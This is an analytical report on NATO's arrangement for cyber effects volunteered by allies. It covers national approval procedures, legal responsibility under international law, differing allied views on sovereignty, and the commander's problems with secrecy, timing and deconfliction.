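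General Renner of the CyOC seemed aware of the difficulty. At a conference in November 2018, he said that capabilities were already available on land, at sea and in the air, and that this "has to become true" in cyberspace, according to C4ISRNET. He added that he was being careful in saying so.

Any ally that made one of these offers, except possibly the United States, could refuse every request without breaking a promise. A state that gave up something valuable in return for such an offer would find it hard to prove it had been cheated.

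### The campaign against Islamic State

NATO's leaders usually cite the war against Islamic State as their example of what volunteered cyber operations can achieve. In October 2018, a reporter asked Stoltenberg whether NATO had offensive cyber capabilities. According to NATO's transcript, he replied that allies had disrupted the group's networks and reduced its ability to recruit, raise money and communicate. He added that NATO was creating a framework to use "the same kind of capabilities" in its own missions and operations. At the London conference in May 2019, he credited allies with suppressing the group's propaganda, disrupting its recruitment of foreign fighters and making it harder for the group to coordinate attacks.

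Fallon had made a stronger claim in 2017. He said that British cyber attacks had helped save lives during the battle for Mosul in Iraq, and that British forces were using the same capability in the fight for Raqqa in Syria. This is difficult to check. The government's news story of that week reported that British aircraft had hit more than 700 targets in support of the Mosul operation and 69 in and around Raqqa, but it gave no figures for cyber operations. Any lives saved would also be hard to attribute to the cyber attacks, because bombing and ground fighting were happening at the same time.

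Allies conducted these operations nationally or within the US-led coalition against Islamic State, not under SCEPVA. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa were both over before NATO leaders announced SCEPVA in July 2018.

Public accounts do not show that a NATO commander asked for the cyber operations against Islamic State and al-Qaeda and that an ally provided them, although official language can suggest this. AFP reported in October 2018 that, according to NATO, "its forces" had used offensive cyber techniques against both groups in Iraq. In June 2021, Stoltenberg told reporters that offensive cyber had been "a tool we used" in the allies' fight against Islamic State, according to Defense Daily.

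The campaign is good evidence that cyber operations can support a conventional war, but weaker evidence that SCEPVA would work. When British cyber operators supported British aircraft, one government controlled both and could weigh the risk to its secrets against the benefit to its pilots. In the American-run Operation Glowing Symphony, US Cyber Command worked for the country that led the coalition. Under SCEPVA, the commander who needs the effect and the operators who produce it may answer to different governments, and one government may have to risk valuable access to enemy networks to protect another's forces. Islamic State was also an easier opponent in cyberspace than Russia, whose large intelligence services can look for intruders and repair its networks.

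### Use through SCEPVA and rehearsal

No SCEPVA operation has been confirmed, but one may have taken place. An ally has little reason to publicise a success, because the adversary might then work out how its systems failed. But NATO has also had few obvious occasions to ask for help. Its mission in Afghanistan mainly trained and advised local forces from after 2014 until it ended in 2021, and its mission in Iraq has done the same since 2018. The allies would most plausibly need SCEPVA in a war against another state, and NATO has not fought one since the arrangement began.

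More public information is available about rehearsals. Shephard Media's *NATO exercises cyber defences as threat grows* seems to describe the 2018 Cyber Coalition exercise. In the scenario, malware infected a water treatment plant and contaminated drinking supplies. Another attack, on the railways, diverted trains carrying NATO troops who were meant to guard polling stations. Specialists in different countries had to work out what was happening and find a solution.

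Robert Buckles, the US Navy officer who directed the exercise, said it was meant to get NATO's cyber teams used to cooperating under pressure. Most of the work was defensive, but the exercise also tested how NATO might use offensive cyber weapons that members had made available. NATO does not appear to have published what it learned from this part.

An exercise like this can test whether a request reaches the right people and whether an ally answers in time for the planners to use the answer. It cannot test whether a government would sacrifice its access to a real network, because the ally loses no access when the adversary is fictional. At least one volunteering state also seems not to have settled how it would rehearse. Several years after the Netherlands made its offer, the Dutch member of parliament who complained about the law also asked how the defence ministry would practise with cyber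 capabilities in NATO and make sure that they worked with those of other allies.

### How the wording changed after 2018

In May 2019 and June 2021, Stoltenberg still spoke only of operations and missions, as the leaders had in 2018. In 2021, he said NATO was "developing and strengthening" its framework for offensive cyber.

At the June 2021 summit, NATO leaders reworded their 2018 pledge to use the full range of capabilities against cyber threats. Defense Daily quotes them as determined to do so "at all times" and to "actively" deter such threats. They also said that NATO would, if necessary, impose costs on those who harmed it. The new wording suggests more interest in responding to hostile activity in peacetime, but it covers all of NATO's capabilities, and the leaders did not tie it to the framework for volunteered cyber effects.

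Later statements were no more specific. In July 2025, the Council condemned Russian cyber activity and again promised to use the full range of capabilities, but its statement did not mention the framework. The declaration from the Ankara summit on 8 July 2026 does not mention it either. In it, NATO leaders described their deterrence as a mix of nuclear, conventional and missile defence capabilities "complemented by space and cyber assets".

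Five days later, the Council announced the strengthened framework in one sentence of a six-paragraph NATO statement about Russia. The statement also took note of British and EU statements on Russia's links to cyber criminals. The announcement added the word "activities" to operations and missions. That word entered NATO's public description of the framework after the 2018 summit and no later than 13 July 2026, though allies may have used it in internal documents well before it appeared in public.

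The word "activities" could matter in practice because NATO uses it for some of its peacetime military work, including Baltic Sentry, a patrol effort it launched in January 2025 to protect undersea cables. If the framework now covers such work, a commander could plan for volunteered cyber effects without a war or a formal operation. But NATO's 2020 doctrine already allowed the Council to approve such use as an exception, so the new word may only describe what was already possible.

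The Council's sentence also leaves out words that had seemed important in 2018. It refers to "cyber effects" without calling them sovereign or saying that allies provide them voluntarily, and it does not mention political oversight. These omissions are not good evidence that the terms changed. C2COE described full national control in May 2026, only two months earlier, and allies would be unlikely to announce that they had given it up through a one-sentence summary in a statement aimed at Russia. "Strengthening" might mean faster handling of requests, better deconfliction or more allies taking part. Stoltenberg also used the word in 2021, and no public change of terms followed.

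### Use below the threshold of war

Since the first offers, reporters and officials have asked whether allies would use these capabilities in peacetime. On 4 October 2018, the day the United States and Estonia announced their offers, the Dutch government revealed that Russian military intelligence had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Stoltenberg and Mattis were promoting the new offers that day, but neither would say that a hostile operation on an ally's territory was a reason to use the capabilities. When reporters asked whether NATO would respond with offensive cyber action, Stoltenberg pointed to the exposure of the attackers and to better defences, and said it would be "very wrong" to speculate about when allies would use their own capabilities. Mattis wanted Russia to face consequences but said that "tit for tat on cyber" was not necessarily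 appropriate.

Hunt went further in 2019, telling the London conference that allies had options for responding to attacks too small to trigger Article 5 and should be prepared to use them. He argued that doing nothing would also be a decision and could itself lead to escalation.

The German Marshall Fund saw more danger in acting. The United States had adopted a strategy of "defending forward" a month before its offer to NATO. That strategy includes disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when the activity falls short of armed conflict. The Fund's brief warned that offensive cyber operations could set off a conventional war and might draw in other allies, especially if nobody could tell a NATO operation from an American one. The Fund still wanted NATO to be able to act faster. Its suggestions included agreeing on response scenarios in advance and possibly widening SACEUR's emergency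 powers. These changes would speed up a response but leave governments less time to notice that they were escalating.

The argument became more public in late 2025, when Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, the Italian officer who chairs NATO's Military Committee, told the Financial Times that the alliance was considering being more aggressive in cyberspace instead of only reacting. He said a pre-emptive strike could count as a defensive action, although this was further from NATO's normal way of thinking. He also raised the legal difficulties and the question of who would carry out such an action. A volunteering ally would have to carry out any offensive cyber operation.

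Russia's foreign ministry called the remarks extremely irresponsible and said they showed NATO was ready to escalate. Russia has an obvious interest in presenting NATO as the aggressor while its own services attack allied networks. Even so, the reply shows that Moscow would be unlikely to accept a cyber operation as "defensive" if NATO acted first.

In September 2026, an unnamed NATO official in Brussels said that SACEUR could ask member states to use offensive cyber capabilities in extremely serious cases, according to the Moldovan news site Deschide.md and, in nearly the same terms, the Lithuanian site Diena.lt. The official was discussing what NATO calls hybrid attacks, which combine sabotage, cyber operations and other hostile acts short of open war. NATO had counted more than 200 such incidents in the previous year, excluding everyday cyber attacks. The official also mentioned malware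 planted in industrial control systems and an unexploded drone packed with explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. The type of explosive pointed to the direct involvement of a Russian intelligence service.

SACEUR could already ask for volunteered cyber effects during an approved operation. It would be new to request them in response to sabotage in peacetime, when there may be no such operation to support. NATO has not said whether the framework it strengthened in July still requires the Council's express approval for such a request.

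## Who authorises a volunteered operation, and who answers for it

The Council must approve the NATO operation that a volunteered cyber attack supports, and the volunteering ally's government must approve the attack itself under its own law. If the attack breaks international law, the volunteering ally will usually be responsible, because its operators acted under its command. NATO may share responsibility in some cases. The allies also disagree about which cyber attacks break international law.

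### The Council's permission and the ally's own

Approval by the North Atlantic Council sets the aims and limits of a NATO operation, but it does not create a right to attack another state. The operation also needs a legal ground, and NATO's AJP-3.20 refers to three: self-defence, a mandate from the UN Security Council, and an invitation from the state where the operation takes place.

The volunteering ally must also follow its national law, which may require a parliamentary vote. An ally can attack on its own authority without asking the Council, but the attack is then purely national. According to a description that NATO officials revised and approved for Breaking Defense in 2018, a member acting with its own forces and legal authorities may choose to inform NATO and coordinate with its plans.

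A cyber attack carried out for NATO and a purely national one could look the same to the adversary, whose technicians would see the same failed network. In 2018, SACEUR was an American general who also commanded US forces in Europe. Breaking Defense suggested that an officer in both posts could "take off his NATO hat" and order his own country's forces to carry out a cyber attack. He would then need American approval but not the Council's.

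### How three allies approve an operation

Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States involve their legislatures at different points. The Danish parliament must normally consent before the government uses force. The Dutch parliament usually hears about a deployment in advance but cannot formally veto it. The US Congress often hears about a cyber operation only afterwards.

Under section 19(2) of the Danish constitution, the government needs parliament's consent to use military force against a foreign state, unless it is defending Danish territory or forces against an armed attack. The Danish defence ministry's *Redegørelse fra den tværministerielle arbejdsgruppe om Folketingets inddragelse*, a report written by a group of officials in the 2015–16 parliamentary session, explains how this rule applies to cyber attacks. It concludes that the need for consent depends on the task and its intended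 effect, not on the choice of weapon. A cyber attack that is likely to kill or injure people, or to cause significant physical damage, needs consent just as an air strike does. This includes indirect harm, such as deaths that result from disabling a military air traffic control system.

The six-hour outage of a supply network in the earlier example might fall below that threshold on its own, because it breaks nothing. But the officials also wrote that the overall effect of the military operation is decisive, and the outage would be part of an air operation against a defended coast. A Danish government would probably ask parliament for consent, since it normally does so whenever it cannot rule out the use of force. If parliament had already approved a Danish contribution to the same NATO operation, that vote might also cover the outage, depending on the wording of the motion.

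The self-defence exception covers only attacks on Denmark's territory and forces, so the government needs consent to respond to an attack on an ally's territory, even when international law allows Denmark to help.

The Danish parliament normally debates such a motion twice, with a committee stage in between, but three quarters of the members voting can agree to shorten the procedure. The UN Security Council authorised intervention in Libya on 17 March 2011. The Danish government proposed sending fighter aircraft the next day, and parliament approved the motion that night. The government can also leave confidential details out of the public motion. But according to the Danish Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsministeriet), lawyers must assess code written for an attack as they would any new weapon. Operators usually have to write such code for one particular target, so this review could take longer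 than the vote.

The Dutch rule is less demanding. Article 100 of the constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it deploys the armed forces to maintain or promote the international legal order, or as soon as possible afterwards if compelling reasons prevent advance notice. The constitution does not give members of parliament a vote on a deployment, though they can make one politically impossible. Dutch governments have generally treated the collective defence of allies as outside this duty to inform. A Dutch minister could therefore approve a cyber operation in defence of Estonia without the prior consent that a Danish minister would need.

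In the United States, the president can authorise a military cyber operation or let the defence secretary do so. A 2017 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation, but it does not require a NATO commander to wait for a vote. Congress later narrowed the "sensitive" category, which mainly covers risky operations against states that US forces are not openly fighting. Other laws may apply to the wider war, including the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without congressional approval.

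These rules are a poor guide to how quickly an ally will reply to a request. Denmark's parliament approved the Libya mission in one night because the government had already decided what it wanted. A government that doesn't need parliament's approval may still take weeks to decide whether an operation is worth losing its access to an enemy network.

### Why the volunteering ally answers for its operators

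A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. If A, the volunteering ally in the earlier example, stops a military supply network during a lawful war and harms no civilians, it has probably breached no obligation. But if the outage also spreads to a hospital because A's lawyers ignored an obvious risk, A may have broken the law of armed conflict.

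The second condition is usually easy to meet. In a 2023 paper reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Denmark (2023)*, Denmark's government accepts that a state may be responsible for the acts of its organs and of others who exercise government authority on its behalf. Military cyber units and civilian intelligence agencies are both organs of the state. A state also cannot avoid responsibility by hiring a company to carry out the attack on its instructions.

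Responsibility is harder to assign when a state lends its forces to an international organisation. The usual starting point is the 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 7, if a state places one of its organs at an organisation's disposal, the organ's conduct counts as the organisation's own when the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. The articles are not a treaty, and they have less state practice behind them than the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility.

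A probably did not place its cyber unit at NATO's disposal. C2COE notes that SCEPVA transfers no forces, so A offered an outage and kept the unit that produced it. On this reading, Article 7 does not apply, and A is responsible for its unit under the ordinary rule for state organs.

If a court took a broader view and treated the operation as a loan of A's unit, it would look at who controlled the conduct that caused the harm. NATO chose the effect and the time, but A's commander gave the orders, chose the method and could stop the attack. This makes effective control by NATO very hard to show. It would be easier to show for an aircraft that a member assigns to a NATO air commander, because that commander may have ordered the particular strike.

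In one contrary decision, *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of the NATO-led force in Kosovo to the United Nations because the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control". If courts applied that looser test to SCEPVA, the North Atlantic Council's political oversight might count for more. But lawyers widely criticised the decision, and the Commission kept effective control as its test four years later. The force in Kosovo also had a chain of command that led to NATO, and A's cyber unit does not.

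### When NATO or another ally shares responsibility

Even if only A carried out the attack, it may not be the only party responsible. Under Article 14 of the 2011 articles, an organisation that helps a state commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the organisation committed it. The 2001 articles contain a similar rule for a state that helps another. According to the Commission's commentary on that rule, the helper must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act.

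A request alone is probably not enough, because the Commission generally did not treat encouragement as a source of responsibility unless it came with concrete support. In the example, however, NATO staff also nominated the supply network as a target, checked it against the law of armed conflict, moved a bombing raid so that A could keep its access, and told NATO jamming aircraft to avoid certain frequencies. A court could reasonably call moving the raid and restricting the jamming concrete support.

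Whether NATO knew enough would depend on what made the attack unlawful. If the supply network served only civilian hospitals, and NATO's staff had seen intelligence showing this, NATO would have chosen an unlawful target. But if the network was a lawful military target and A used code that it knew would spread to civilian systems, NATO, which had no access to the code, may have had no reason to expect the harm. The secrecy that protects A's tools would then also protect NATO legally.

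This gives NATO an incentive to ask A fewer questions, because knowing less may improve its legal position. That is a poor reason not to ask, since commanders cannot properly assess a method they know nothing about. Under AJP-3.20, an attack is unlawful if its effects cannot be controlled, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. NATO's staff could at least ask A to confirm in writing that it had made this assessment and to list any civilian services at risk. A could do so without revealing the method, but a court could later consider what NATO had learned.

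Another ally could share responsibility. If C had supplied a map of the network knowing that A would use it to attack a hospital, C could be responsible for its help. An ally that only voted for the NATO operation in the Council is less likely to be responsible, because membership of an organisation does not by itself make a state responsible for what the organisation or its other members do.

### A server in a third country

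Cyber operators often send their commands through other people's computers so that the victim cannot easily trace them. Suppose A reaches the supply network through a commercial server in a country that has no part in the war. The attack's main effect is still on the adversary, but A has used equipment on another state's territory without asking that state.

Whether this is unlawful depends partly on what sovereignty means in cyberspace. All the allies accept that a state has authority over the computers on its territory. They disagree about whether another state breaks international law simply by interfering with those computers, or only if the interference also breaks another rule, such as the ban on using force or on coercing the government.

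The latest survey of allied views is *International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations*, by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. They found that 17 allies had published their own positions by early 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Another ten had only joined a common EU declaration of November 2024, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain sees it as a guiding principle that cannot itself be breached, a view the United States partly shares. Kasper and Veersalu warned that an ally's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees.

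Britain stated in a reservation to AJP-3.20 that it does not accept that international law contains a specific rule on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention, which applies when a state uses coercion in matters another state is entitled to decide for itself. France's armed forces ministry has taken the broadest position of the allies that Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, compared for the Lieber Institute in 2020. It regards any cyber attack by a state on French digital systems, or any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, as a breach of sovereignty.

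Denmark falls between them. According to the position reproduced by CCDCOE, it treats sovereignty as a rule, but a cyber operation that causes only negligible physical effects or loss of function would generally not break it. Interfering with data or services that a government needs for its basic functions can break the rule even if nothing stops working. Norway also treats sovereignty as a rule and judges each case by the nature of the operation, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences, as CCDCOE records.

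The table applies three of these positions to A's server. The results are inferences, since none of the governments has ruled on these facts.

| What A does in the third country | British position | Danish position | French position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents space on the server and sends commands through it | No breach | Probably no breach | Unclear, because the transit may not count as an effect |
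| Breaks into the server but leaves its services running | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Makes the server fail for six hours | No breach unless it is coercive | Depends on the scale and the services lost | Breach |
| Interrupts tax collection that runs on the server | No breach unless it is coercive | Possible breach, even without physical damage | Breach |

A footnote in AJP-3.20 states that a cyber operation may breach sovereignty depending on the context, and Britain was the only ally to record a reservation. If Britain were the volunteering ally, its lawyers could approve a break-in that French lawyers would call unlawful, even though both governments had approved the same NATO operation. The reservation might protect Britain in an argument about its own conduct, but it would not bind the country where the server stands. It would be less useful to NATO. If a court asked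 whether NATO had helped with a wrongful act, the footnote would make it difficult for NATO to argue that no rule on sovereignty exists.

The third country may have duties of its own. Most allies think a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations, but Britain and the United States do not regard this as a binding duty in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery. Under Denmark's version of this duty, the third country would have to take reasonable steps to stop A if it knew of the operation and the harm to the other state was significant. A could ask the third country for permission first, which would remove the sovereignty problem. But asking would reveal the operation, and a country that agreed could share responsibility if the attack was unlawful.

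The law of neutrality adds another difficulty in wartime. Under a 1907 Hague convention, the warring sides may not move troops or convoys of munitions across neutral territory, but a neutral state does not have to stop them from using its public telegraph and telephone cables. Lawyers can compare A's malicious code to either a convoy of munitions or a telegram. Since NATO leaves this question to each ally, one may decline a route through neutral territory that another would use. An ally may not even know which country a system is in, because cloud services can make this hard to establish, as the Royal Danish Defence College points out in Denmark's cyber doctrine.

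### Acting for another ally in peacetime

The allies also disagree about whether one state may take countermeasures on another's behalf when a hostile cyber operation is unlawful but too limited to count as an armed attack. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the victim state may use to make the offender stop. Estonia said in 2019 that other states may take them for the victim, and France said the same year that they may not, according to the Lieber Institute. Denmark considers the question unsettled but thinks such countermeasures might be lawful when the offender has breached an obligation owed to the whole international community and the victim asks for help.

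NATO also calls this area of law unsettled for states and international organisations. Suppose Russia disrupts Latvia's tax service and Estonia volunteers to disable the servers used in the attack. Estonia may consider this lawful even though it was not the victim, while France may consider it a new violation. France could block NATO's approval in the Council, but Estonia could still act on its own authority.

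If the attack on Latvia were serious enough to count as an armed attack, the right of collective self-defence would give Estonia a firmer legal basis. But under AJP-3.20, Latvia and each state that comes to its defence must independently assess who was behind the attack. Estonia could not excuse an attack on the wrong country by pointing to the Council's decision.

### How much legal distance NATO gains

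NATO officers have distanced the alliance from attacks carried out under SCEPVA. General Renner said in 2018 that a nation would field a cyber effect "under the national responsibility", according to Breaking Defense. This is largely right about whose act it would be. The volunteering ally keeps the command that would otherwise bring NATO within Article 7 of the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, and a request alone would not make NATO responsible under the rule on aid or assistance.

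NATO's request for the outage is a stronger ground for holding it responsible than the benefit to its aircraft. States and organisations are not responsible for an act simply because it helped them. But under Article 17 of the 2011 articles, an organisation is responsible if it gets around one of its own obligations by authorising a member to do what the organisation itself may not do, and the member acts because of that authorisation. A victim could argue that the Council's mandate and the commander's request amounted to this. NATO could reply that it asked for a lawful effect and that A alone chose an unlawful method. That reply would be convincing if the fault lay in A's code, but much less so if NATO had chosen a hospital as the target.

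NATO could also become responsible for the operation by claiming it afterwards, because Article 9 makes an organisation responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Praise for an ally would probably not be enough, but a formal statement that NATO had carried out the attack might be. Officials who speak loosely of what "we" did in cyberspace, as Stoltenberg did about Islamic State, have probably not changed anyone's legal position.

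In practice, a case against a state may be more useful to a victim. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so Yugoslavia brought separate cases against ten NATO members over the 1999 bombing. The court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the bombing was lawful. The victim of a volunteered cyber attack would face the same jurisdiction problem and would also have to identify the ally responsible. It might have good evidence that the attack supported a NATO operation but very little evidence that A carried it out.

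## What secrecy and national control cost the commander

A NATO commander who relies on a volunteered cyber operation may hear late whether it will happen, cannot test it beforehand, and may never learn exactly what it did. Allies could ease these problems by sharing more about their cyber capabilities, but they mostly choose not to, because a capability can become worthless once adversaries know about it.

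### Why states guard these capabilities from allies

Cyber operators who meet strong defences can rarely add force, as an air force can by sending more aircraft or heavier bombs. To enter a well-protected network, they usually need a weakness that the defender has missed, as Mikkel Storm Jensen, a Danish army major, explains in *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022), an article in the journal Defence Studies. The weakness may be a software flaw, an unchanged password or an employee who clicks on a certain kind of email. A defender who discovers it can usually fix it quickly and cheaply.

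Access to a network takes longer to replace than a missile. A missile's designers do not need to know which building it will hit, but a cyber tool often has to fit one particular combination of software and equipment. Jacobsen (2019) points out in *NATOs offensive cyberspaceoperationer* that a state that has broken into a possible enemy's network in peacetime must also keep its tool working, because a routine update can disable it, and that more tools need more technicians. Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took years to develop and test, and could no longer damage them after it was discovered.

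NATO's *AJP-3.20* warns that an adversary may also capture and re-engineer a tool, then use it against other targets or the state that made it. Jensen reports that criminals had adapted parts of Stuxnet by September 2010. His other examples mostly involve tools that were lost, so they are better evidence of the danger of losing a tool than of using one. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 exploited flaws targeted by tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had lost, and WannaCry disrupted British hospitals for days. An ally that receives a copy of a tool can lose it too.

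The most serious loss may be a source of intelligence. Spies and attackers often use the same weakness, and an attack gives the defender a reason to look for it. When Jensen wrote, one officer headed both US Cyber Command and the NSA, so one person could weigh an attack against the possible loss of intelligence. NATO has nobody in that position, because one ally may provide the attack while another runs the intelligence source.

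Allies tell one another less about offensive cyber capabilities than about nuclear weapons. General information about nuclear forces is public, and allies have discussed nuclear matters in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group since 1966. An enemy that knows how many nuclear submarines Britain has still cannot easily stop their missiles, so openness about nuclear forces does less harm than openness about cyber tools would.

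### The disclosure dilemma

Governments can often share intelligence without revealing where it came from. In Jensen's example, one ally tells another that an enemy ship will sail at midnight but does not say how it knows. During the Second World War, Britain passed on intelligence from broken German codes and let its allies believe that spies had collected it.

In the earlier example, ally A promised to stop a military supply network for six hours with a cyber attack but kept its method secret. Before relying on that promise, the commander needs to judge whether the attack will work, whether it is lawful and what else it might damage. The commander can't fully answer these questions without knowing the method. Either A discloses enough to put its tool and intelligence sources at risk, or NATO accepts an effect it cannot properly judge.

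Jensen describes three possible outcomes. First, A may share the details with the other allies, or at least with the most influential ones, which for most members means the United States. NATO could still turn the offer down, and A would have revealed its secret without gaining anything. Second, A may share only the effect, under SCEPVA, so the other allies accept the risk that it fails, breaks the law as they understand it, or ruins one of their own operations. Third, A may attack without telling anyone, perhaps even after NATO has declined its offer, and the other allies may face the adversary's response without having had a say in the attack.

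The outcome probably depends on which country A is. Jensen thinks Denmark would find it hard to refuse if the United States asked for details, because much of what Denmark gains by helping is goodwill in Washington. The United States would face much less pressure to explain itself, and might expect forgiveness if it acted alone. He infers this from the allies' relative power, not from known cases, but it seems likely. If he is right, NATO would know least about the operations of the United States, its most capable member.

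Jensen says he takes the problem to its theoretical extreme. In practice, A can answer some questions without describing its code, although the commander would have to take A's word for it. At a conference in November 2019, Massimiliano Signoretti, a lawyer at the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, said he expected commanders to lack confidence in approving capabilities they did not possess, according to C4ISRNET. He also expected providers to have trouble keeping their secrets from those commanders.

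### What the commander cannot plan around

The most obvious loss is time. If the commander has to assign missiles by 18 March, an offer that arrives on 19 March may be no more useful than a refusal. In a 2022 JAPCC essay, Jan Kallberg, Todd Arnold and Stephen Hamilton of the US Army Cyber Institute expected that requesting and releasing a capability voluntarily would take "days, or even weeks", and doubted that a fast-moving war would allow this. Their estimate is a judgement, since no SCEPVA request is public, but it is plausible for a decision that may involve ministers, lawyers and an intelligence agency.

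An ally that answers early may be unable to keep its promise. As Jacobsen points out, an ally that promises an effect at a set time must believe both that it can act now and that it will still be able to act then. A firm promise made three weeks ahead is therefore less reliable than one made three hours ahead, but three hours leaves the commander little room to change the plan.

Planners also lack an inventory of members' offensive cyber capabilities. NATO evaluates whether the ships and battalions that members pledge meet its requirements, but Jensen found that it collects no information in advance about what members have for offensive cyber operations. This may have changed a little. Crowther wrote for the Atlantic Council in 2026 that NATO works with allies to track capabilities, although he did not separate offensive from defensive ones.

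Without an inventory, allies cannot easily divide the work. In 2004 Denmark gave up its submarines and land-based air defence to concentrate on forces it could send abroad, which made sense because other NATO members still had both. No ally can make a similar choice about cyber access. Three intelligence services might spend years breaking into the same air-defence network while none targets the railway that supplies it, and NATO might discover the gap only when it asks for help.

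Damage assessment is less reliable even when the volunteering ally is honest. According to Jacobsen, defenders increasingly watch intruders and feed them false information instead of expelling them at once. A's operators could sincerely report that the supply network was down while the adversary's staff were ordering missiles on another one. A decoy can fool a bomber pilot too, but NATO can photograph the target afterwards from its own aircraft, whereas it has no independent view inside an enemy network. NATO's AJP-3.20 also notes that cyber effects may seem intangible to people not directly involved, which makes their military value harder to quantify.

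All this pushes commanders towards conventional weapons. Jensen argues that the worse the consequences of failure, the more likely a commander is to choose an alternative such as a missile strike. Jacobsen similarly expects allies to use cyber effects mainly when the target does not decide whether an operation succeeds, when conventional weapons would struggle to reach it, or when NATO wants damage it can reverse. He imagines repeated server failures and confused messages that wear an enemy down. He also notes that Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, was disappointed with what American cyber forces had achieved against Islamic State.

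The usual counterexample is Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian nuclear site, in which a cyber attack reportedly manipulated Syrian radar to let the aircraft through. The target was decisive, and the pilots' lives depended on the cyber attack working. But Israel commanded both the pilots and the cyber operators, so its planners could ask anything about the method, which a NATO commander often could not do.

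A fallback makes such a risk tolerable, but it cancels some of the savings expected from the cyber effect. A's outage is worth trying first because it may spare the bridge on the supply route, but it is a weaker reason to buy fewer missiles, since the commander still has to hold a missile ready as the fallback.

### When allies' operations collide

David Bailey, a senior lawyer at US Army Cyber Command, told the same 2019 conference that it would be difficult to achieve the level of coordination "that we're used to in military operations", according to C4ISRNET, because the contributing country keeps command. Air forces avoid collisions by telling each other where they will fly, but a cyber force that did the equivalent would reveal which networks it had entered.

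The most common harm would probably be the loss of an ally's intelligence source. Jacobsen gives the example of a "loud" Danish attack that leads an adversary to repair a flaw that British or American intelligence was also using. Allies can also interfere with each other's attacks. If two of them have tools that exploit the same flaw, and one is saving it for an enemy's air defences while the other uses it on a propaganda website, the enemy may repair the flaw so that neither ally can use it.

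The damage can also reach allied networks. Once an attack exposes a flaw in a commercial product, criminals may exploit it against companies or hospitals that have not installed a patch. The volunteering ally could tell the others which product to fix, but a warning before the attack might alert the adversary, and one afterwards would reveal the method. The United States has an internal procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell companies about it. Jacobsen found nothing similar at NATO in 2019, and thought this was probably because members disagree about how to balance spying, defence and attack.

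Jensen expects allies to skip most deconfliction and accept that they will sometimes shut down one another's sources. That may be too pessimistic about the few intelligence services that already work closely together, but it is probably right about the other allies.

### An illustration with five volunteers

A commander who cannot rely on one ally to carry out a cyber attack can ask several. This helps less if the allies tend to refuse or fail for the same reasons. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, not estimates of what any ally would do.

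Suppose a commander needs one effect, and each of five allies has a 30% chance of delivering it. If their decisions and access are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one delivers is about 83%.

Now suppose that a political obstacle blocks all five allies at once 40% of the time. The rest of the time, each ally delivers with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each ally's reliability is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the chance that at least one delivers is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 58%.

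| Allies asked | At least one delivers, if independent | At least one delivers, with the shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 9 | 96% | 60% |

An average of 1.5 allies out of five deliver in both cases, but with a shared obstacle their successes tend to fall on the same days. The commander often has two or three offers on a day when one would be enough, and none on many of the days when the obstacle appears. Even a hundred volunteers could not raise the chance that at least one delivers above 60%, whereas halving the chance of the obstacle to 20% would raise the figure for five allies to about 78%.

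A planner who studied each ally separately would not see the difference, because every ally delivers 30% of the time in both cases. The planner might expect to need a fallback about one time in six, when the true figure was more than two in five.

Allies sometimes refuse together. In March 2026, European allies declined American requests to help protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz during US and Israeli operations against Iran, and some, reportedly including Spain, France and Italy, restricted American use of their bases or airspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026). Many of them objected that Washington had launched the strikes without consulting them. Those requests came from one ally rather than NATO, and were for conventional rather than cyber help. SCEPVA normally supports an operation the North Atlantic Council has already approved, so some shared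 objections would have come up before the commander asked for a cyber effect. Others could appear later, for example if the adversary threatened to retaliate against any state that attacked its power grid.

The obstacle can also be technical. Three allies may offer to disrupt the same network by exploiting the same flaw, so that one repair would block all three attacks. Because each ally keeps its method secret, the CyOC may have no way of knowing that its two backups would fail along with its first choice. Legal disagreement among allies, however, can help. Britain and France interpret the law on sovereignty differently, so a legal problem that stops one may not stop the other.

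The number of volunteers is also misleading if some of the nine have little to contribute. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that only a few members, such as the United States, Britain and Canada, have military-led cyber forces set up for offensive operations. Only two or three of the nine might be able to act against a difficult target, and those few often share intelligence with one another.

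### Proposals for closer sharing

Jensen suggests that allies stop treating every tool as equally secret. Some are ordinary malware, similar to what criminals use, and reveal almost nothing about how a state collects intelligence. Others depend on a rare flaw or a hidden source. Allies could share the ordinary tools and keep the rest to themselves. Jensen thinks they have not done so already partly because intelligence services have a long habit of secrecy. The proposal is sensible and would give away few secrets, but ordinary tools work mainly against poorly defended targets, and the network that controls an enemy's missiles is unlikely to be one.

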